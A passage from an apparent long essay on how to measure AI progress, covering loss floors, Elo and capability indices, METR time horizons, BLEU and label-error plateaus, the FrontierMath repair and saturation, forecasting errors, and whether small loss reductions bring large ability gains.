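A logarithmic compute axis can hide falling absolute gains, as in the o1 charts that Ord discussed, but it suits a period in which compute grows exponentially. At the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated, compute grows tenfold about every 20 months, so equal distances along the axis represent equal periods of time, and a straight line means steady progress per year. If a laboratory instead increased its compute each year by the amount it has now, the next tenfold increase would take nine years and the one after that 90. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that exponential growth in compute can persist only if revenue grows quickly enough to justify it, which it has so far.

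On log-log axes, a floor E bends the line for the total loss L. The line's slope is −a·(L − E)/L, which approaches zero as the loss nears the floor, even though the exponent a is constant. Subtracting the floor straightens the line only if the estimate of the floor is right. The line is straight only if each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the plotted loss. The next table shows that fraction for the invented models, whose true floor is 2.

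| Floor subtracted | First increase | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| 1.90 | 47% | 44% | 40% | 33% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.05 | 52% | 53% | 57% | 67% |

Plotting the total loss shows a pronounced slowdown. Subtracting an estimate of the floor that is 0.1 too low leaves a milder slowdown, and subtracting one that is 0.05 too high makes progress appear to accelerate. Both errors are smaller than the 0.13 gap between the two published estimates of the Chinchilla floor. Researchers who fit the floor along with the other constants expect the total loss to bend, so the bend is more likely to mislead people who see only the chart.

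### Elo ratings

Several groups have proposed units that might mean more than loss or accuracy. The oldest comes from chess. A player's Elo rating predicts results through the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Elo is the logarithm of another quantity, Bradley–Terry strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other.

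Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent in a game without draws, then gains 400 Elo points twice. The second gain adds much less than the first to its win rate, which goes from 50% to 91% to 99%, but ten times as much to its odds of winning, which go from 1 to 10 to 100. According to Fogelson and colleagues, experiments with Hex, Connect Four and other board games found that Elo rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. The odds of beating a fixed opponent then follow a power law in compute.

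Unlike most scores, Elo has meaningful intervals, since a 100-point difference always multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. But those intervals measure only the odds of winning. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so further rating points are useless to someone who only wants to beat people. Researchers can also give chatbots Elo ratings, by having users choose between two answers or by comparing scores in programming contests. A model with 1,000-to-1 odds of beating another in such a contest isn't necessarily a thousand times as useful to a software company.

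### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats benchmarks somewhat like opponents. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted its underlying model to 1,324 scores, from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They used the logistic formula of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

score = σ(α·(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and σ is the logistic curve. An optimizer fits C, D and α to all the scores at once. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the index can compare even models that share no benchmark.

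The zero and unit of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the original scale, and Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch describes the index as an interval scale, which can have any zero and unit. In theory, it says, a gain of 10 points should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the index, but other things we care about need not rise in proportion to it.

Scores on individual benchmarks do not rise in proportion to Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The index puts a March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126, OpenAI's o3-mini at 140 and GPT-5 at 150. On OTIS Mock AIME, a test of contest mathematics, the three scored 1%, 77% and 87%. The 10-point rise on the index from o3-mini to GPT-5 came with little improvement on that test, but the score on the harder FrontierMath more than doubled, from 11% to 25%.

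The main weakness is that the intervals depend on the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, improving from 27% to 50% corresponds to one unit of capability, and improving from 50% to 88% corresponds to two. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve because it is simple and scores tend to follow an S shape, but another S-shaped curve might fit about as well and space the models differently. Similarly, test designers fit IQ scores to a bell curve, which doesn't establish that the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145.

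The index also depends on which benchmarks people build. If capability growth were slowing but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty than the last, scores on the new benchmarks would still climb quickly from 0% to 100%. The slope α is meant to correct for this, but it does so only if every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the related flaw that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. They also say it is unclear what a given capability score means in absolute terms.

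On this scale, each tenfold increase in compute brings a roughly constant gain in capability. Within three families of LLaMA models, capability rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. The gain per tenfold increase was about 0.39 of the original units on average, or a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the estimates range from 0.28 to 0.46 across the families, each of which has only four models.

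### METR's time horizon

David Rein, a researcher at METR, says in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the group was "trying to have a Y-axis, basically". Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to track progress over many years, but almost any task can be measured by how long it takes a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has an AI agent attempt the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its chance of success as a function of the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon, h, is the length at which the fitted chance is 50%. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p, where β is the steepness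 of the curve:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

Hours have a true zero and meaningful ratios, but converting them to capability is difficult. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the latest doubling would have added as much capability as all earlier progress combined, going back to the first computers, which few people would accept. A natural alternative is to measure capability by the logarithm of the horizon, since the time people need may itself grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Exponential growth in the horizon would then be linear growth in capability.

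Ho and colleagues' data show how little separates the two pictures. Across the models with both measurements, they found that

time horizon ≈ e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

with C on the original capability scale and an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which looks like steady progress on the index but multiplies the horizon by 7.6. Combining this formula with the LLaMA result gives a rough estimate of the return to compute: ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon about fourfold. That is a growing gain in hours per tenfold increase, and still a falling gain per added unit of compute.

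Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

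The growth rate also depends on how the time horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data on human attempts to find the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than people. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. *How to game the METR plot* recovers METR's trend using only each model's overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths, and a fixed steepness for the curve relating success to task length. The horizon is therefore largely a transformation of an ordinary benchmark score, though expressing it in human completion times makes it easier to interpret.

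Within METR's own definition, the doubling time is fairly stable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The individual horizon estimates are imprecise. A METR researcher who helped create the measure (METR, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

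METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in mid-2026. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Work inside companies may also follow a different curve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the ECI with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would leave the growth rate unchanged, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October.

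### Three accelerations and one straight line

Whether progress has sped up is another question about intervals. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and tested how well each predicted the results of later models, mainly over the following six months.

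Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fitted each of these best, one for models without reasoning and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's rules may explain this, because they allow a model only five attempts and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

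The three accelerating measures support one another less than they appear to, because all of them rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Many of the newer benchmarks also test multi-step reasoning. If they separate reasoning models more sharply than the older tests separated earlier models, and the fitted curves don't fully correct for this, steady progress would appear to speed up at about the time the benchmarks changed. Ho and colleagues found that their method for detecting accelerations in the index falsely detected one in 38% of simulations that had none.

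Any exponential growth in the time horizon accelerates when the horizon is measured in hours. Epoch used the logarithm of the horizon, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, so the acceleration it found means that the horizon grew faster than its earlier exponential trend.

### Economic value

Money is a ratio scale that people already use to compare unlike things. A researcher could measure a model by the market price of the work it can do or by the revenue it earns. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a singularly important metric because it determines how long developers can keep increasing their compute.

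Prices, however, reflect what is scarce among people. Rein, a METR researcher, gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers in the 1940s, when it was slow, paid work for human "computers". Someone judging by its price would have expected the task to be hard for machines, but they soon did it almost for free. Rein notes a similar puzzle in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate.

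Revenue can change even when a model's ability does not. It can rise because more customers have heard of the product, or fall because a competitor offers the same ability more cheaply. Fogelson and colleagues observe that in a winner-takes-all market, the company with the best model can collect the whole reward even if its lead is tiny. A very small technical improvement would then bring that company a very large return but perhaps be of little value to its customers.

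### How a decision fixes the unit

People can still ask whether a larger model is worth its cost to them. Suppose five models try to fix bugs in a company's software. An engineer repairs whatever each model leaves unfixed, at $100 per bug. At a second company, the bugs are in a payment system, and each failure costs $10,000.

| Cost per attempt | Bugs fixed | Average cost per bug, first company | Average cost per bug, second company |
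|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | $51 | $5,001 |
| $2 | 75% | $27 | $2,502 |
| $4 | 90% | $14 | $1,004 |
| $8 | 96% | $12 | $408 |
| $16 | 98% | $18 | $216 |

Both companies see diminishing returns in dollars. The first should stop at the $8 model because the next one costs more than it saves, but the second should buy the most expensive model. A third company will let a model work unsupervised only if it fixes at least 95% of bugs, so it gains nothing from the second and third models and nearly everything from the fourth. The METR researcher says some tasks need a success rate above 98% before they are worth automating.

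Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point with two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible between checks. Better models eventually improve this success rate very little, because it cannot exceed 100%. The other engineer wants the agent to complete the longest task it can at a tolerable error rate, and task length has no upper limit.

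They use this to ask whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. Suppose a leading laboratory's compute grows a hundredfold per generation and a smaller developer's grows tenfold, both start with a 10% error rate per step, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the error.

| Generation | Accuracy per step, smaller developer | Accuracy per step, leader | Steps at 50% success, smaller developer | Steps at 50% success, leader |
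|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97.5% | 14 | 27 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 99.4% | 27 | 111 |
| 3 | 98.75% | 99.8% | 55 | 443 |

The gap in accuracy narrows from 2.5 percentage points to 1.1, while the gap in task length widens from about 14 steps to 388. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually vanishes on any measure with a maximum. On a measure that has no maximum and grows smoothly enough, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

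Forecasters of AI's effect on the world can't use a single customer's costs to choose a unit, but they can still choose an outcome to measure. METR mainly wants to know when AI systems could greatly speed up AI research, so the natural unit is how much faster the research goes. The METR researcher warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take longer. Converting time horizons into a speedup would require records of how long people spend prompting the agents, waiting for them, checking their output and writing code themselves.

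## Whether BLEU and accuracy stop rising because of the model or the test

A BLEU or accuracy score can stop rising because models have stopped improving at the task or because the test can no longer measure their improvement. Researchers can tell which by rescoring the same outputs with another metric, correcting errors in the answer key, setting harder questions, or having people judge the output. If better models then outscore weaker ones again, the old test caused the plateau.

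### BLEU and the size of translation models

Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, found that a translation model's loss falls as a power law in its size and training data. They also proposed that BLEU rises exponentially as the loss falls:

BLEU = c·e^(−k·L)

L is the loss, and c and k are fitted constants. Under this formula, BLEU can level off far below its maximum of 100. Suppose c is 100, k is 1, and the loss is a floor of 1.0 plus a reducible part that halves with each tenfold increase in size.

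| Relative size | Loss | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 16.5 | – |
| 10 | 1.4 | 24.7 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 30.1 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 33.3 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 36.8 | – |

BLEU cannot pass 36.8 here because the loss cannot fall below 1.0. In translation, much of that minimum loss comes from the test, because most sentences have several good translations and even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which one the human translator chose.

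Gordon and colleagues' largest model had only 56 million parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) studied models with up to 3.5 billion. They increased model size only by adding layers, and trained the models on 2.2 billion pairs of English and German sentences so that a shortage of data would not limit the larger ones.

Most subject areas had two tests. For translation into German, a *source-original* test starts with text written in English, and the reference is a professional's German translation. A *target-original* test starts with text written in German, which a translator has put into English. The model translates the English back into German, and the reference is the original text, in natural German.

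On target-original tests, BLEU rose consistently as the loss fell. On source-original tests, the loss also fell as models grew, but BLEU got worse beyond a certain size. The references in source-original tests are translations, which tend to be simpler and less varied than text written directly in a language, so a fairly small model can learn to predict them. By the fitted laws, a model 2.5 times as large as the baseline of about 280 million parameters would bring the reducible loss below 0.05 on every source-original test, while the target-original tests would require a model 11 times as large as the baseline.

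Translation models appear to gain nothing from size beyond several hundred million parameters if they are judged only on source-original tests. These tests are hard to dismiss as artificial, because people usually want translations of text originally written in the source language.

To check whether BLEU caused the decline, Ghorbani and colleagues rescored the translations with BLEURT, a neural network that other researchers had trained to predict human ratings. BLEURT scores declined in the same way, so BLEU's counting of word sequences cannot be the whole explanation. But both metrics compared the translations with the same references, so the references could still have contributed to the decline. The search procedure could have contributed too. The loss depends on the probability a model gives to the reference, whereas BLEU depends on the sentence the model produces. Ghorbani and colleagues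 produced those sentences with a search method they had tuned for the baseline model and did not retune for the larger ones. They released all the translations, so human raters could still settle whether the larger models translated worse.

The difference between the two kinds of test seems to appear only when researchers change the model's size. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) reports that when they add training data instead, the loss on most tests falls with similar exponents, whether the source or the target text is the original.

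### How a good translation loses points

BLEU can also reward a translation that gets a fact wrong. Suppose the reference is "The government announced the decision on Monday".

| Translation | Matching sequences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The government announced the decision on Sunday | 6/7, 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 | 81 |
| Ministers made the decision public on Monday | 4/7, 2/6, 0/5, 0/4 | 0 |

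The first translation gets the day wrong, and the second is correct. BLEU's errors on single sentences like these mostly cancel out over a whole test set when one system is much worse than another. Good systems differ more in wording, and BLEU does not measure whether one wording is better than another.

Reference translations can favor one style. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), Freitag, Grangier and Caswell argue that human references cluster around the stiff language typical of translations, which often follows the source sentence closely. Systems that also stay close to the source match these references more often. The researchers had linguists rewrite the references as freely as they could without changing the meaning. BLEU scores dropped sharply, since few systems would produce the same free wording, but BLEU's ranking of English-to-German systems from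 a 2019 competition agreed better with human ratings. Adding more ordinary references did not improve that agreement for high-quality systems.

The test with much lower scores was therefore the better one. If a BLEU score depends so heavily on who wrote the reference, we can infer little from a plateau at 35 or 45 about how much room for improvement remains.

Translation researchers have largely moved to other measures. In 2022, neural metrics agreed with expert ratings better than BLEU did at WMT, the field's main annual competition, and the organizers of its metrics task put "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their results. COMET, one of the most common neural metrics, uses the source sentence as well as the translation and the reference. For the final rankings of its 2025 translation task, WMT relied on people who marked the errors in each translation and scored it. The organizers also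 chose harder texts and subtitled their report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*.

### Translation plateaus that came from training

Some plateaus in translation came from the models themselves. Ghorbani and colleagues built another training set by back-translation, a common way to get more sentence pairs. They collected German web documents, had a model with 380 million parameters translate them into English, and trained new models to translate that English into the original German. Beyond about 400 million parameters, larger models fitted the training data better but had a higher loss on every test.

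The loss got worse on both natural and translated references, so neither BLEU nor an unusual reference can explain the plateau. The researchers suspect that a model stops benefiting from size once its capacity exceeds that of the model that produced its data, but they did not test this. A laboratory could have seen this plateau while the scaling law for ordinary data still held.

Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, found two further cases. They pretrained a model with three billion parameters on up to about 130 billion tokens of web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or a mixture of two of these. At several points along the way they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on translation pairs and measured its BLEU score. When the pretraining text suited the task, BLEU followed a logarithmic law:

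BLEU = (log(A·D^α))^β

D is the number of pretraining tokens, and A, α and β are fitted constants. If β is 1, each tenfold increase in D adds the same number of BLEU points. The gains shrink if β is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Isik and colleagues fitted the formula to the four smallest amounts of data, and it predicted the scores for larger amounts well. The formula has no maximum, but BLEU cannot exceed 100, so the formula must fail at some point, though it held over the range they tested.

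BLEU barely rose with more pretraining when the researchers fine-tuned on very large sets of translation pairs, up to 21 billion tokens. The pretrained models scored little or no better than a model trained on the pairs alone. With smaller sets, more pretraining did raise the score, so a general failure of BLEU to measure progress does not explain the plateau. The translation pairs probably already taught the model most of what it could have learned from pretraining.

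The other case involved English-to-French translation by a model pretrained only on English and fine-tuned on 42 or 210 million tokens. As pretraining continued, the model's BLEU score rose at first, then fluctuated and sometimes fell, while its loss on the translation task kept improving along a power law. The brevity penalty stayed at 1 throughout, so BLEU must have fallen because the translations shared fewer word sequences with the references.

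COMET scores followed the same pattern, which suggests that the translations did get worse. The flattening score was right here, and a developer relying on the loss would have kept adding unhelpful data. Isik and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the pretraining text and the task, and they measure the match by the share of pretraining text in the task's two languages. By that measure, French or Romanian text has no overlap with English-to-German translation. Models pretrained on either still followed the logarithmic law on that task, so the absence of the task's languages from the pretraining text is not enough to cause the decline.

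These results also limit where Gordon and colleagues' formula applies. BLEU and loss moved together in English-to-German translation, roughly as the formula predicts, but had no consistent relation in English-to-French.

### Wrong answers in the key

Accuracy has a simpler problem, which is that a model loses points for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use as its test, are wrong. Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the academic exam, are faulty. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% had errors, including wrong answers and unclear wording.

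Suppose the answer key is wrong for 6% of the questions and a model always loses the point on those. The table shows the model's score as it halves its error rate on the rest.

| Errors on sound questions | Measured accuracy | Gain in points | Fall in measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.6% | – | – |
| 5% | 89.3% | 4.7 | 31% |
| 2.5% | 91.7% | 2.4 | 22% |
| 1.25% | 92.8% | 1.2 | 14% |
| 0% | 94.0% | 1.2 | 16% |

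A researcher who fitted a scaling law to the first four rows would find a floor of 6% and could mistake it for a limit of the network. Real models don't always lose the point on a mislabeled example, however, because they can learn the mistakes labelers tend to make.

Part of the apparent progress on ImageNet came from models learning the habits of the original labelers. In *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues collected new, more careful labels, allowing several for a photograph with several objects. The gains of recent models were considerably smaller on the new labels than on the old. The corrected labels therefore showed that improvement had slowed more than the official scores suggested, rather than revealing progress that the old labels had hidden.

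A new test can also show whether researchers have tuned their models to the old one. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set from new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, by a slightly larger margin. Progress on the old test was therefore real, at least up to 2019. Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new photographs were selected, so even a careful copy of a test can differ in difficulty from the original.

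### FrontierMath before and after its repair

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, has hidden progress, and models have also reached the top of its scale. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 problems. Most came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each condensed several weeks of research into a question that a computer can grade. The best score at the July 2025 launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch warned then that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

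The middle scores below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the rest come from henry.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

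In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the tier's last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that each problem had been solved by at least one model. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

The rise from 38% to 83% coincides with corrections to the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians then checked them one by one. The June release, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7.

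If models could not score on any of the 19 faulty problems, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then mean it solved about 61% of the sound problems. On that assumption, fixing the faults accounts for about 23 points of the 45-point gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The true share is probably smaller, because some corrections may have been minor.

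Correcting errors in a test can show whether the test or the model was responsible for a failure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. The automatic grader had mishandled one problem, and regrading showed that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had already solved it. The other problem was misstated. Epoch corrected it and retested every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem, and the other models still failed. Epoch also found a misstated problem among its public examples, where several models had been correctly answering the question as written.

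An apparent ceiling on the easier tiers, 1 to 3, was even more misleading. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported GPT-5's results on 290 problems, with up to 32 attempts at each.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
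| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

The gains shrank with every doubling of the number of attempts, and the total seemed unlikely to reach 50%. Another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no solution. Across all runs, the models Epoch had tested had together solved 57% of the problems. Epoch estimated that further attempts would raise this to at most 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were out of reach for the models of the time.

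The June revision corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems (43%) in these tiers. Many of the problems that seemed too hard may therefore have had no answer that the grader would accept. The plateau still partly reflected a limit of GPT-5, since other models solved problems that GPT-5 failed on every attempt. The best way to measure that limit would be to retest GPT-5 on the corrected problems.

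The rules of a test can also hold scores down. In November 2025 Epoch allowed models ten times as many tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out of tokens. GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so the limit could have lowered its score by at most three percentage points, but it would have restricted later models more because they reason for longer.

### Harder problems and human graders

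Astra's near-perfect score on Tier 4 is weak evidence of how much further mathematical ability can improve. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. They chose them for their interest and difficulty, though most are less famous than the great problems of mathematics. Each AI system had a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

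This test has the opposite weakness, since it cannot rank the four systems that scored zero. Problems of intermediate difficulty are more informative. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, provided ten of them in October. Mathematicians had already solved them, with proofs of no more than 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the AI solutions without knowing which system had written them. Astra solved seven problems, two more than OpenAI's model had solved in the previous round. ProofCouncil, a system that makes many calls to Astra, solved nine but cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra.

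Within about two months, Astra scored 98%, 70% and 3% on three tests of advanced mathematics. Its ability can hardly have varied that much, so the difference comes from the problems and the form of answer required. The human graders also caught weaknesses that a check of the final answer would miss. For example, only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

Tier 4 has only 41 problems, so it can barely distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Astra. Their scores differed by three problems, or about seven percentage points, and a score of 90% on a test this size has a standard error of nearly five points.

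High scores could be misleading if a model had seen the answers or found a way around the mathematics. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20, which gives no sign that access helped. According to henry's report in QbitAI, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

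### Forecasting a score with a maximum

Forecasters underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The writer Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year early.

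Todd says one reason was misreading the scale. If ability grows steadily, an increase from 2% to 4% reflects about the same gain in ability as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as comparable to one from 10% to 12%. The logistic curve supports the first comparison at low scores, where each equal step in ability multiplies the score by nearly the same factor. The comparison fails at higher scores, since a score of 60% cannot double.

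An extrapolation can depend heavily on the choice of scale. FrontierMath began in November 2024 with scores below 2%. If we count these as 2% and extend the rise from there to 40% at the same number of points per month, we get 66% for September 2026. Extending it on a log-odds scale gives 88%, much closer to the 94% that models reached. This calculation was made in hindsight from only two scores, and the June repair also raised the result, so it does not establish that log-odds are the right scale. But it does show how a forecaster who extends a trend in percentage points can underestimate progress when scores are about to enter the steepest part of the curve.

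Forecasters also underestimated measures that have no maximum score, so the maximum does not explain all their errors. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies, may prove too high. Todd thinks a big reason for the early misses was uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which continued.

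## Whether small reductions in loss still bring large gains in ability

Developers can often predict a large model's loss to within a fraction of a percent, but users care about what the model can do. Critics who say scaling laws describe only perplexity accept that larger models have gained new abilities so far, but see no guarantee that this will continue. If models can do only the kinds of task that occur in their training text, more text will stop helping once it adds no new kinds of task.

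Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that small reductions in loss can still bring large gains in ability. A model first learns simple patterns, such as which letters and words are common, and these account for most of the fall in loss. Later it has to learn facts, keep track of who knows what in a story, and follow an argument. Each of these skills improves only a few predictions, so the loss barely changes, but they require most of what people mean by intelligence. Gwern compares this to human behavior, where nearly everyone walks and picks up cups equally well, and people differ mainly in a few difficult decisions.

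A small reduction in loss could reflect a large gain in ability. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on a hard step of reasoning, such as the result of a calculation. If a model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%, their loss falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0045. Another model could get the same reduction by making every correct token 0.45% more probable, for instance from 0.500 to 0.502, without learning to reason. The size of a reduction in loss therefore isn't enough to determine what the model has learned.

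*First principles on AI scaling*, which the blogger dynomight wrote before the details of GPT-4 were known, fits a curve to the losses and BIG-Bench scores of just three models. It projects that halving the reducible loss of the best models, from 0.24 to 0.12, would raise BIG-Bench performance by around 17%. Dynomight warned readers not to trust the curve, and thought further reductions in loss might do little.

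OpenAI's recent figures suggest that small reductions in loss can still bring large gains in ability. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. The figures are hard to interpret because the later models also had much more reinforcement learning. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objects that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

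### Image models close to their floor

The clearest early evidence that ability can keep improving as the loss levels off comes from image models. Tom Henighan's group at OpenAI trained models to predict pixels, then fine-tuned them to classify small ImageNet photographs. As the models grew, their pixel-prediction loss flattened toward the floor the group had fitted, but their classification error kept falling along a power law, well beyond the size at which networks trained only to classify began to overfit.

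A rough calculation shows how a model could get much better at recognizing images while its loss barely changes. A 32-by-32 color photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If a good model needs about 3 bits to encode each number, the whole photograph takes about 9,200 bits. Identifying its category from 1,000 options takes at most 10 bits. Learning everything about the category would therefore reduce the loss by about a thousandth, which would hardly show on a chart.

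The result shows that a model near its loss floor can still be learning something useful. Absolute returns still diminish, because under a power law each tenfold increase in size reduces classification error by less than the one before. The result also doesn't transfer directly to language, because much of the loss on photographs comes from fine variations in color that are irrelevant to the category, while a larger share of the information in text may matter to its meaning.

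### Thresholds and straight lines

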